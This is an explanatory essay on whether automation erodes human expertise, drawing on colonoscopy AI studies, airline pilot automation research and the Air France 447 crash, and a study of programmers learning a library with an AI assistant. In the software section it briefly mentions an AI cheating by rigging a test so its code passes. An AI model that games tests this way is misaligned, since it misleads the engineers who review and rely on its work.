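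An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. If she finds adenomas in 50 of 200 patients, her rate is 25%, however many each patient has. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later or to die of it. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, think this is probably because the rate reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel.

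AI systems for colonoscopy draw a box on the live video around anything that resembles a polyp. They miss some polyps, which the endoscopist is supposed to find herself. If she gets worse at finding polyps without the AI, she will probably also get worse at noticing the ones it misses.

### The drop in unaided detection

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their experience averaged nearly 28 years. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, it turned on automatically on randomly scheduled dates and stayed off on the others.

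The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with those performed without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after that point, to give the doctors time to get used to the AI.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI arrived, with AI off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
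| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |
| All | 28.4% (226 of 795) | 22.4% (145 of 648) | −6.0 |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true size of the drop is very uncertain. After adjusting for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the researchers estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been before, which is equivalent to the detection rate falling from 28.4% to about 21.5%.

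Centre 3 accounts for about half of the drop. At the other three centres combined, detection fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, a drop that could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues point out that rates at the highest centres may have fallen partly because those centres had been lucky before. But in that case the two lowest centres should also have improved, and they didn't.

The doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, about 6 per 100 colonoscopies. They found six cancers before the introduction of AI and eight afterwards. If they were missing more adenomas, these were probably mostly the less dangerous ones. However, advanced adenomas and cancers are too rare for a study of this size to rule out a moderate decline in how often doctors found them.

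### Detection with the AI on

On days when the AI was on, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients (186 of 734). That was about three percentage points more than they found without it in the same months, and about three points less than before they had it. Either difference could be due to chance.

The doctors seem to have become worse at finding adenomas whether the AI was on or off. If they had only come to depend on it, they should have done badly when it was off but well when it was on. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which this system raised the detection rate by about a fifth, so doctors who were as good as before should have found adenomas in about 34% of patients with its help. They found them in only 25.3%. If the AI helped them as much as it did in the trial, their rate without help must have fallen to about 21%, which is close to the 22.4% they achieved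 when it was off. If the AI was no help in Poland, the doctors were still detecting less both with and without it.

A loss of skill could have this effect, but so could a change in the patients or working conditions. The figures fit less well with the idea that doctors made less effort only when the AI was off.

Budzyń and colleagues argue that trials of AI for colonoscopy may exaggerate its benefits. Most of these trials use patients examined without AI as the comparison group, but those patients' doctors may have used AI at other times and become worse without it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist replies that this argument is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

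*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) avoided the problem. It studied American veterans' clinics, some of which had been randomly chosen to receive AI. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 clinics that got it and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 clinics still without it. The gain can't be explained by doctors performing worse after getting used to AI, because the comparison clinics didn't have the system. If AI can raise a clinic's overall detection rate, it is odd that the Polish rate fell even on days when the AI was on.

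### Patients, workload and scheduling

Patients examined without AI after its introduction had a median age of 59, compared with 62 for those examined before, and 45% were men, up from 38%. Adenomas are less common in younger people and more common in men, but adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. However, the age adjustment only separated patients under 60 from those aged 60 and over, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

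On 1 January 2022, midway through the study, Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme. This freed appointments, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have been less likely to have adenomas for unrecorded reasons, such as a clear colonoscopy a few years earlier. Zhou considers differences between the patients a major concern, even after the adjustments.

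Workload may also have played a part. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 and suggests that doctors may have been rushed or tired. However, the study covered only diagnostic colonoscopies, and many of the additional ones probably filled appointments meant for screening. The doctors' total workload may therefore have grown much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies did.

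The study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. These data would have been useful because doctors who are rushing or making less effort are likely to finish sooner.

The way the centres assigned patients to AI is a weaker explanation. Zhou says it is unclear whether all the patients examined without AI after its introduction were randomly assigned to that group. Staff who knew the schedule could, for example, have booked the patients most likely to have polyps on AI days. But moving patients between days can't change the overall rate at which doctors found adenomas, which fell from 28.4% of patients before the AI arrived to 24.0% across all 1,382 colonoscopies afterwards.

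*Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends to the possible causes. Detection rates can drift on their own, as they did at the veterans' clinics without AI, but the drop there was less than one point.

### Skill, effort or self-trust

Osmani also doubts that doctors with nearly three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. The small number of procedures they did with AI makes this even less likely. In the period the researchers analysed, the average doctor performed about 39 diagnostic colonoscopies with AI and 34 without it. Even if the AI was on for all 400 procedures the researchers left out, the average doctor had used it for only about 60 in total. The doctors were also still practising without AI nearly half the time. The pilots whose manual flying deteriorated had gone much longer with little practice.

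Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in so short a time. They say this to rule out that the doctors had become worse for reasons unrelated to AI, but it is also a reason to doubt that AI had made them less skilled.

Habits can change faster than skills. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when deciding without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes moved less when they watched colonoscopy videos with AI. A doctor who spends Monday waiting for the AI to mark polyps may search less actively on Tuesday without it. If she also searches less on Monday and the AI only partly makes up for it, detection will fall on both days, as it did in Poland. This explanation fits the results better than a loss of skill. But the participants'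 eyes moved less only while they were using the AI, so the experiment doesn't show that the habit carries over to work without it.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, describe the change as "skill reallocation". They argue that when AI reliably detects polyps, endoscopists may focus less on each image and more on other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They think this is safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI fails. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI and scheduling regular practice without it. Their explanation is plausible, but if doctors had used the freed attention well, they should have found more adenomas with AI than they did before it was introduced.

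In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov point out that the AI doesn't warn doctors when they have exposed too little of the bowel or withdrawn the camera too quickly. They also mention sessile serrated lesions, which look different from adenomas and can also lead to cancer. The Polish detection rate didn't include these lesions. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that any loss could be greater for these lesions because finding them takes more mental effort. At the veterans' clinics, AI increased detection of adenomas but not other lesions, so doctors still had to find the others mostly by themselves.

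Reduced self-trust is harder to assess because nobody asked the Polish doctors how confident they were. With the AI off, they had no advice to defer to, so they can't have been deferring the way mammogram readers did when they accepted wrong suggestions. A doctor who has come to doubt her own judgment might ignore a faint bump she would once have examined. But she might also search for longer or remove more polyps just in case, which would raise her detection rate.

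The little evidence available comes from doctors elsewhere. For *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used AI. Those early in their careers tended to rely on it and said it made them more confident. Most of those late in their careers distrusted it, found its false alarms distracting and stopped using it. Nearly all the Polish doctors had practiced for many years, so if they resembled the late-career Canadians, they are unlikely to have lost confidence in their own judgment after a few weeks. The comparison is loose, though, because there were few interviews and the Polish doctors used AI on a schedule rather than by choice.

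Budzyń and his co-authors say in their reply that they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions. This is more cautious than the word "deskilling" in their title. They found that doctors detected fewer adenomas after AI was introduced, but couldn't show that the doctors had become less able to detect them.

### Three years at a Japanese centre

Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists from January 2021 to December 2023 at a single Japanese centre where half of the examination rooms had AI. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists carried out these procedures.

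The researchers classed doctors as high detectors if their adenoma detection rate before AI was at least 25%, and as low detectors otherwise. They tracked each group with a running score of results above or below expectation, which makes gradual changes easier to see. Both groups improved when they used AI. Without it, high detectors still improved over the three years, while low detectors neither improved nor got worse.

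An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called these results reassuring. It also noted that the study took place at one centre, included no beginners and had developers of the AI system on its team. The editorial said the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but the Polish study included only highly experienced endoscopists.

The length of the studies might explain their different results. The way the doctors were exposed to AI can't easily do so, because both the Japanese and the Polish doctors worked with and without it during the same period. Over three years, doctors may improve for reasons unrelated to AI, and if experience added more to their skill than AI took away, their unaided detection would still rise. Okumura and colleagues had no group of doctors who never used AI, so they can't tell how much the high detectors would have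 improved without it. And because they looked for a trend after the AI's introduction, they might have missed a sudden drop in the first few weeks, when the Polish decline occurred.

It is also possible that AI had little or no effect on unaided detection in either country, and that the disruption to screening caused the Polish decline. The Japanese study can't rule out a small loss of skill, but it would probably have detected a drop as large as the Polish one if that drop had persisted or grown over three years.

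More troubling, Henry and East noticed that doctors in the Japanese data found more advanced lesions without AI. They suggest that AI distracts doctors with trivial polyps. *Reply to Henry and East* acknowledges the difference but stresses the small numbers. In groups of the same size, doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas (those with the most abnormal cells) without AI and 72 with it. The gap in invasive cancers was wider, at 31 compared with 16. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so more patients with cancer may have ended up in the rooms without AI. But if Henry and East are right, a doctor's detection rate could rise with AI while she became worse at finding the lesions that matter most.

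### Taking the AI away in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they used AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. They analysed 5,013 colonoscopies and counted those in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Mori was also an author of the Polish study.

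| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its rate before AI. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a drop of about five points to a rise of about two.

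The experienced Norwegians performed an average of about 180 colonoscopies in the phase with AI. The average Polish doctor could have performed at most about a third as many with AI during the study. If the Polish doctors had lost perceptual skill after so little use, the Norwegians should have lost at least as much. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect was temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any bad habits the Norwegians had developed may have worn off.

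The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so whatever they missed may have been mostly small, and the Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 millimetres. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may have paid it little attention and kept searching as they always had, which would have kept them in practice.

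The results for the inexperienced doctors don't show whether AI interfered with their learning. After adjustment for differences between individual doctors, the group performed about as well after AI as before it, although an average of 17 months passed between the first and last phases. Similar doctors who never used AI might have improved in that time or might already have reached a plateau. The study had no such group for comparison, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the final phase.

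*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 77% of American physicians said they worried that over-reliance on AI would make them lose skills. For colonoscopy, the evidence so far gives doctors more reason to worry about searching less carefully while AI is part of their routine than about a lasting loss of ability.

### A trial that could settle the question

A better trial would randomly assign endoscopists, or whole clinics, to work with or without AI for at least a year, and then test all of them without it. Changes in season, patients or national policy would affect both groups, so a difference between them would be good evidence that AI was responsible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a six-percentage-point drop like the Polish one, the trial would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group, and more to account for differences between doctors.

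Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. Such trials need fewer doctors, but if AI has lasting effects, doctors who use it first will carry those effects into their period without it. Assigning each doctor to one condition throughout avoids this problem.

The researchers would also have to separate skill from effort. Before and after the year, they could show doctors recorded colonoscopies and pay them for every polyp they found. Doctors who did as well as before on the recordings but found fewer adenomas in their patients would still have the skill but not be using it fully. Inspection times and eye movements would show whether they were searching less. To measure self-trust, the researchers could ask doctors to point out doubtful spots on the recordings, say how sure they were about each one, and decide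 whether to remove it.

The study of veterans' clinics already had a randomly chosen group with AI and a comparison group without it. Turning the AI off on random days at the 42 clinics that had it would have shown how well their doctors performed unaided. Dominitz and colleagues say AI's effect on endoscopists' skills is still unknown.

According to Syfrah (2026), a website that lists clinical trials, a small trial is under way in Larissa, Greece, to test whether AI affects how people acquire colonoscopy skills, not whether experts lose them. Ten trainees will learn either with or without AI and then switch. Researchers will compare the adenomas each trainee finds with those found by a supervising expert, and they expect to finish collecting their main data in March 2027.

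## Airline pilots and the loss of practice at manual flight

Airline pilots have handed far more of their work to machines than endoscopists have, and over a much longer time. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, describes how early airmail pilots often followed railway tracks, with one landing light angled down to show the rails at night. Wiley Post had an autopilot when he flew around the world in 1933. Today's pilots can program a computer to fly the route from take-off to landing, and they spend much of the flight monitoring it.

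### What the automation does

On a Boeing 747-400, the autopilot moves the controls and the autothrottle sets the engine power. A flight director calculates how the aircraft should move and displays instructions, so even a pilot with her hands on the controls may only be following them. The flight management computer tracks the aircraft's position and changes course at each point on the programmed route. An alerting system called EICAS detects failures, alerts the crew and often displays a recommended response.

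Pilots are still supposed to check the flight computer's work. When it chooses where to begin the descent, they should make a rough calculation of their own, and when it takes up a new course, they should look at the chart. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, point out that such checks could keep pilots in practice, and contrast them with an approach they call "set it and forget it".

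The checks pilots make have also changed. Pilots once compared their position with landmarks on the ground, but now they mostly check whether the cockpit displays agree with one another. Mosier gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. Investigators believe that the crew meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. But the autopilot was in a different mode, in which the setting "−33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft flew into a mountainside. The autopilot was working as set, so there was no malfunction to trigger a warning.

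### False engine warnings

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) describes a simulator experiment in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down a healthy engine while another was on fire. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of these pilots shut down the healthy engine, although other indicators contradicted the advice. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. The automated checklist therefore seems to account for about 50 of the 75 percentage points, and the other errors might have happened anyway.

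In later simulated flights, EICAS displayed a false engine fire warning. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of fire. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, yet wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that an EICAS message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

Mosier reports that pilots who shut down an engine after a fire warning in these simulations "remembered" several other signs of fire that had never appeared, and gave them as their reason. The pilots seem to have abandoned their own standards in response to the warning, but they may have felt that they were acting on their own judgment. A drop in self-trust, at least as they experienced it, is therefore a poor explanation for what they did. If an airline had asked them whether they had checked the warning, they would also have given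 a sincere but false answer.

*Automation Bias*, a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested pilots who flew aircraft with modern electronic displays. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, it found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission, in which they missed a problem when no alert came. Mosier suggests that experience can lead pilots to see what they expect to see. Experience likewise seemed to help mammogram readers less when the AI left a tumour unmarked.

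Pilots who felt more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This fits Dormandy's view that self-trust includes holding oneself to doing one's best. Careful pilots may also be more likely both to feel accountable and to check the automation. When Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots more accountable, the pilots' performance did not significantly improve.

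People can make these errors without losing any skill. In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students, who did not have years of flying experience, responded to gauges and map markers in a simple flight simulation lasting just over an hour. Half had an automated aid that told them when to respond. The researchers told them that the aid sometimes failed but that the instruments were always right. When the aid failed to signal six events, the students using it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students working without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 out of six false prompts.

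The aid also increased the students' correct responses over all 100 events, from about 84 to about 89. As in the reasoning experiments, the total alone did not show the harm.

In a second experiment, adding another student to watch the instruments, as a second pilot would in an airliner, made no difference to either kind of error. Telling students that they must verify the aid's prompts didn't help either, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each prompt. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the number of false prompts they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many events when the aid gave no prompt. Skitka says that a parallel study of two-pilot crews also found automation bias.

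### Hand-flying and the thinking behind it

Casner and colleagues tested what 16 working 747-400 pilots could still do without automation, using a full flight simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged 17,844 flight hours, nearly three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. Each flew for a total of about five hours around an airport most had never used. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but was told not to point out problems or suggest solutions.

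The pilots flew some stretches on autopilot, some by hand with the flight director's instructions, and some by hand without them. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised flying by hand without the flight director on real flights. Most still flew well by hand. On the arrival, with both autopilot and flight director off, they strayed from 1 of 48 assigned courses and missed 5 of 48 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet. With the autopilot on, they strayed from no courses and missed one altitude by that much. The differences were not statistically significant.

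Pilots controlled their speed better with less automated help when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. They strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases with the flight director and autothrottle, and in 2 of 32 without them.

The pilots had more trouble when they had to navigate with radio beacons instead of the computer. All but one could tune the beacon, and all but one reached it, so they hadn't forgotten how the equipment worked. But seven of the 16 misjudged the point where they should abandon the approach, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four did not descend to an altitude they had read on the chart and said aloud. Only one pilot got through the arrival, approach and missed approach without any such error. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a mental picture of the aircraft's position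 is "flat-out intellectual work".

The researchers then introduced three instrument failures, after secretly switching off the EICAS warnings that would have alerted the pilots to them. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots took each step.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Strayed from course or altitude, or neared a stall | Diagnosed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
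| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings false | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, even without a warning. They were worse at identifying the problem and flying safely in the meantime. When the altimeter lagged, all five pilots who didn't look at another altimeter drifted off their altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who did look. They disregarded the flight director to follow the faulty altimeter, so they weren't simply trusting automation too much.

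The false airspeed was a harder test because every airspeed indicator in the cockpit was wrong. All but one of the pilots slowed down until they set off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the controls when the aircraft is close to stalling. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, as they should, but only five added power. Half the pilots set off the warning four to 13 times.

Casner and colleagues conclude that the pilots had kept their hand-flying skills but that their thinking skills had faded. They tested each pilot only once, so the decline is an inference. The pilots may never have been much better at diagnosing strange readings, or the navigation tasks may have been harder than the flying ones. A normal co-pilot would also have caught some of the mistakes.

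Older research makes the inference more plausible. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then retested them after four months without flying. They had kept most of their skill at the controls but had become significantly worse at tasks such as recalling procedures and tracking the aircraft's position. A review cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) likewise found that people lose unused mental skills faster than unused physical ones.

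The pilots mostly struggled to keep track of the situation and recognise faults, which is bad news for people who oversee AI. Those tasks are much closer to what a radiologist or programmer does when checking a machine's work. Bainbridge's argument had seemed to apply best to manual skills, which an overseer of AI rarely needs.

### Attention while the computer flies

Following the computer's work closely should have given pilots daily practice at navigation. Casner and colleagues interrupted pilots about every two minutes to ask what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the flight management computer on, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves.

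Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the displayed airspeed was false (correlation 0.76). With only 16 pilots, these estimates are imprecise, and the true value of the first could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The researchers suggest that the poorer performers had got out of the habit of following the flight and that their skills had faded as a result. Another possibility is that people who find it hard to concentrate make more mistakes whether or not they have spent years using automation.

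A pilot who hasn't been paying attention also has a reason to doubt herself. Aviation Today suggests that when the computer and the instruments disagree, she may assume that she has missed something instead of suspecting a fault in the hardware or software. Her inattention is higher-order evidence, like the altitude in the philosophers' story about the pilot with too little oxygen. If she really has been inattentive, her doubt is reasonable, and perhaps so is deferring to the computer. Her mistake was to stop watching in the first place. This is only a trade magazine's suggestion, and none of the pilot experiments described here measured whether pilots who practised less had less confidence in themselves.

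### Recent practice and total experience

Pilots' manual flying skills also decline when they don't practice enough. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand in a simulator, following the needles that show whether the aircraft is on the correct path. Gan and Gan report that recent practice predicted the pilots' performance more strongly than total flying experience or time since flight school.

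Haslbeck and Hoermann mainly compared short-haul pilots, who land often, with long-haul pilots, who may land only a few times a month. The long-haul pilots flew less accurately. They had less practice at every part of landing, with or without automation, so the result is better evidence for the importance of practice than for the effect of automation. Seniority and preference also influence which pilots fly long-haul, so the two groups weren't randomly assigned.

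The results are compatible with those from the 747 pilots. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, such as being 300 feet off the assigned altitude, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured smaller deviations from the path. A pilot can become noticeably less precise and still land safely. But a long career doesn't guarantee that she has kept the skill, and an airline that judged who could take over by total hours would be using the weaker predictor.

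### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, concluded in its final report in July 2012 that ice crystals had probably blocked the airspeed probes while the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet. Because the airspeed readings no longer agreed, the autopilot and autothrust disconnected, and the flight controls lost their normal protection against stalling.

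The airspeed readings were wrong for about a minute at most. The crew could have kept the aircraft level by setting a known nose angle and engine power, which is the basis of the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, stalled and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds at one point, but the investigators found that the crew never recognised the stall.

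The BEA's explanation includes both the pilots' training and the equipment. Neither co-pilot had trained at high altitude in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The flight director's bars disappeared and came back several times, and may have led the crew to think they were right to pull up. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed became too low for the system to treat as valid, so lowering the nose, which was the right action, at times set the warning off again.

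The investigators had no earlier test of how well these pilots flew by hand at altitude, so they couldn't show that the pilots' skill had declined. Commentators still often cite the crash as proof that automation erodes flying skill. The lack of training the investigators identified is closer to never learning a skill than to losing one, since airline pilots normally cruise on autopilot and get little chance to learn to fly by hand at that altitude. A sudden failure at night, with conflicting warnings, might also have confused a well-practised crew.

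The NASA experiment suggests that the crew of Air France 447 weren't unusual in finding the situation hard. When the simulator showed false airspeed readings, 15 of 16 very experienced pilots came close to a stall. But 15 of the 16 also worked out what was wrong, which the Air France crew did not manage in time. Before the accident, other A330 and A340 crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and flown on safely.

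### Advice, audits and the 90-day rule

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) noted a rise in manual handling errors. It encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in training and normal operations, because constant use of automation does not reinforce manual flying skills. Later that year, a working group of government and industry recommended that airlines give pilots opportunities to practise those skills.

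The FAA had no good way of knowing whether airlines took this advice. In 2016 the Inspector General of the Department of Transportation, who audits the FAA, found that the agency was not in a good position to tell how often pilots flew by hand, and that it had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use and monitor automation stayed proficient without it. In 2022 the FAA issued an advisory circular on managing the flight path, which again recommends that pilots practice flying by hand, but airlines don't have to follow it.

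Under a rule still in force in 2026, airline pilots may fly passengers in a type of aircraft only if they have made at least three take-offs and landings in that type in the preceding 90 days. This keeps them from going months without handling the aircraft. But pilots can meet the rule with the flight management computer, moving map and EICAS all working, in which case they get no practice at the navigation and fault-finding that gave the 747 pilots the most trouble. Reactor operators in the United States, by contrast, must practise specified abnormal events every year.

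Some kinds of practice may not help much. Eleven of the 16 pilots at NASA said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on. Casner and colleagues doubt that this keeps instrument scanning sharp, because the flight director already calculates what the pilot should do. Seven said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others on the three failures. The researchers suspect that such training covers a few familiar failures that pilots learn to recognise. They recommend more practice at navigation and diagnosis, possibly on ordinary computers, which would be much cheaper than a full simulator.

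Regulators still can't say how much practice is enough. In September 2026, Gan and Gan concluded that neither the aviation evidence nor the colonoscopy results show whether changing the amount of practice affects people's later ability to detect errors unaided, or how long retraining takes to restore that ability. To find out, someone would have to record how much each pilot practises and test the same pilots repeatedly over several years.

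### How far the comparison with AI advice holds

Flight automation performs a narrow task. The crew has programmed the route and knows the assigned altitude, so a pilot can check the autopilot against the altimeter. A lawyer who asks an AI to summarise a contract has no comparable instrument, and checking the summary may mean reading the contract herself, which is the work the summary was meant to save. However, a pilot who doubts a stall warning has to act in seconds, while the lawyer can usually leave the summary until the next morning.

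Autopilots and AI advisers also fail differently. An autopilot that can't continue usually disconnects with an alarm, as it did on Air France 447, and the pilot's main difficulty is then flying the plane herself. An AI that misses a tumour or invents a detail in a film usually gives no alarm, so the overseer's first difficulty is noticing that anything is wrong. Her situation is closer to the crash near Strasbourg, where the automation was working normally, and to that of the students who overlooked gauges because their aid didn't alert them.

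Pilots also have to pass regular simulator tests, where the examiner knows what has failed and what the pilot should have done. These tests give pilots the outside evidence of their ability that radiologists often lack. They also give the airline a chance to discover that a pilot has lost a skill before she needs it. If a hospital or bank never tests its staff without the AI, the staff could lose as much skill as the pilots did, or more, without anyone finding out.

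Another difference is that all 16 pilots tested at NASA had practised flying extensively without autopilot or flight director during their first training. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for pilots who train differently. A pilot can keep a skill through years of disuse only if she learned it well to begin with, and people who train with an AI may not learn it well. This difference may matter more as today's trainees replace their teachers.

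## Software engineers who must review code written by AI

Software engineers often learn new parts of their job with an AI already doing the work. Their oversight also affects AI most directly, because some of the code they review is used to build the next AI systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026, engineers at Anthropic were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

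Mistakes in this code can be expensive. For example, an AI might make a small error in the program that selects training data for a new model. If no engineer notices, the company trains the model on the wrong data and has to retrain it if someone later discovers the error. The same engineers are also supposed to notice when an AI cheats, for example by rigging a test so that its code passes.

Many software engineers already supervise AI without following its work closely. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve work without understanding it. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

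### Learning a library with an AI assistant

An engineer can't review code well unless she knows how it ought to work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers learn this when an AI helps them. They gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a library (ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. All of them programmed in Python at least weekly, but none had used Trio. Half could ask a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

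InfoQ (2026) reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. With a gap this large, a random person from the group without AI would outscore one from the AI group about 70% of the time. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, though this difference could be due to chance. But everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time, so an employer who looked only at finished work would have preferred the AI group.

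The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. They suggest, plausibly, that participants with AI got less practice at working out why code fails, since the typical participant with AI ran into one error while programming, compared with three for the typical participant without AI.

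The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
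| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. But participants chose their own approach, and those who asked about concepts may already have been better programmers or more interested in Trio.

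AI help can also improve learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people. Access to an AI assistant raised their scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant for explanations, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access.

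Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as they could and paid everyone the same $150, whereas an engineer who expects to work with a library for years has more reason to learn it. On the other hand, a coding agent can plan and carry out a whole task by itself, so it requires even less of its user than a chat assistant does.

Anthropic, which ran the study, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years' coding experience. People without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Experienced programmers are also beginners when they first use a new library.

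### Self-trust without the skill

The low scorers are a small example of never-skilling. A radiologist who has accepted an AI's labels for a year can remember reading scans well before that, and old biopsy results may confirm that she did. An engineer who had an AI write all her Trio code has no such record. On Zagzebski's account, trusting herself would include assuming that her judgment of Trio code is reliable, which she has little reason to do. Roush's rule for correcting one's confidence doesn't help her either, because she doesn't know how often she is right.

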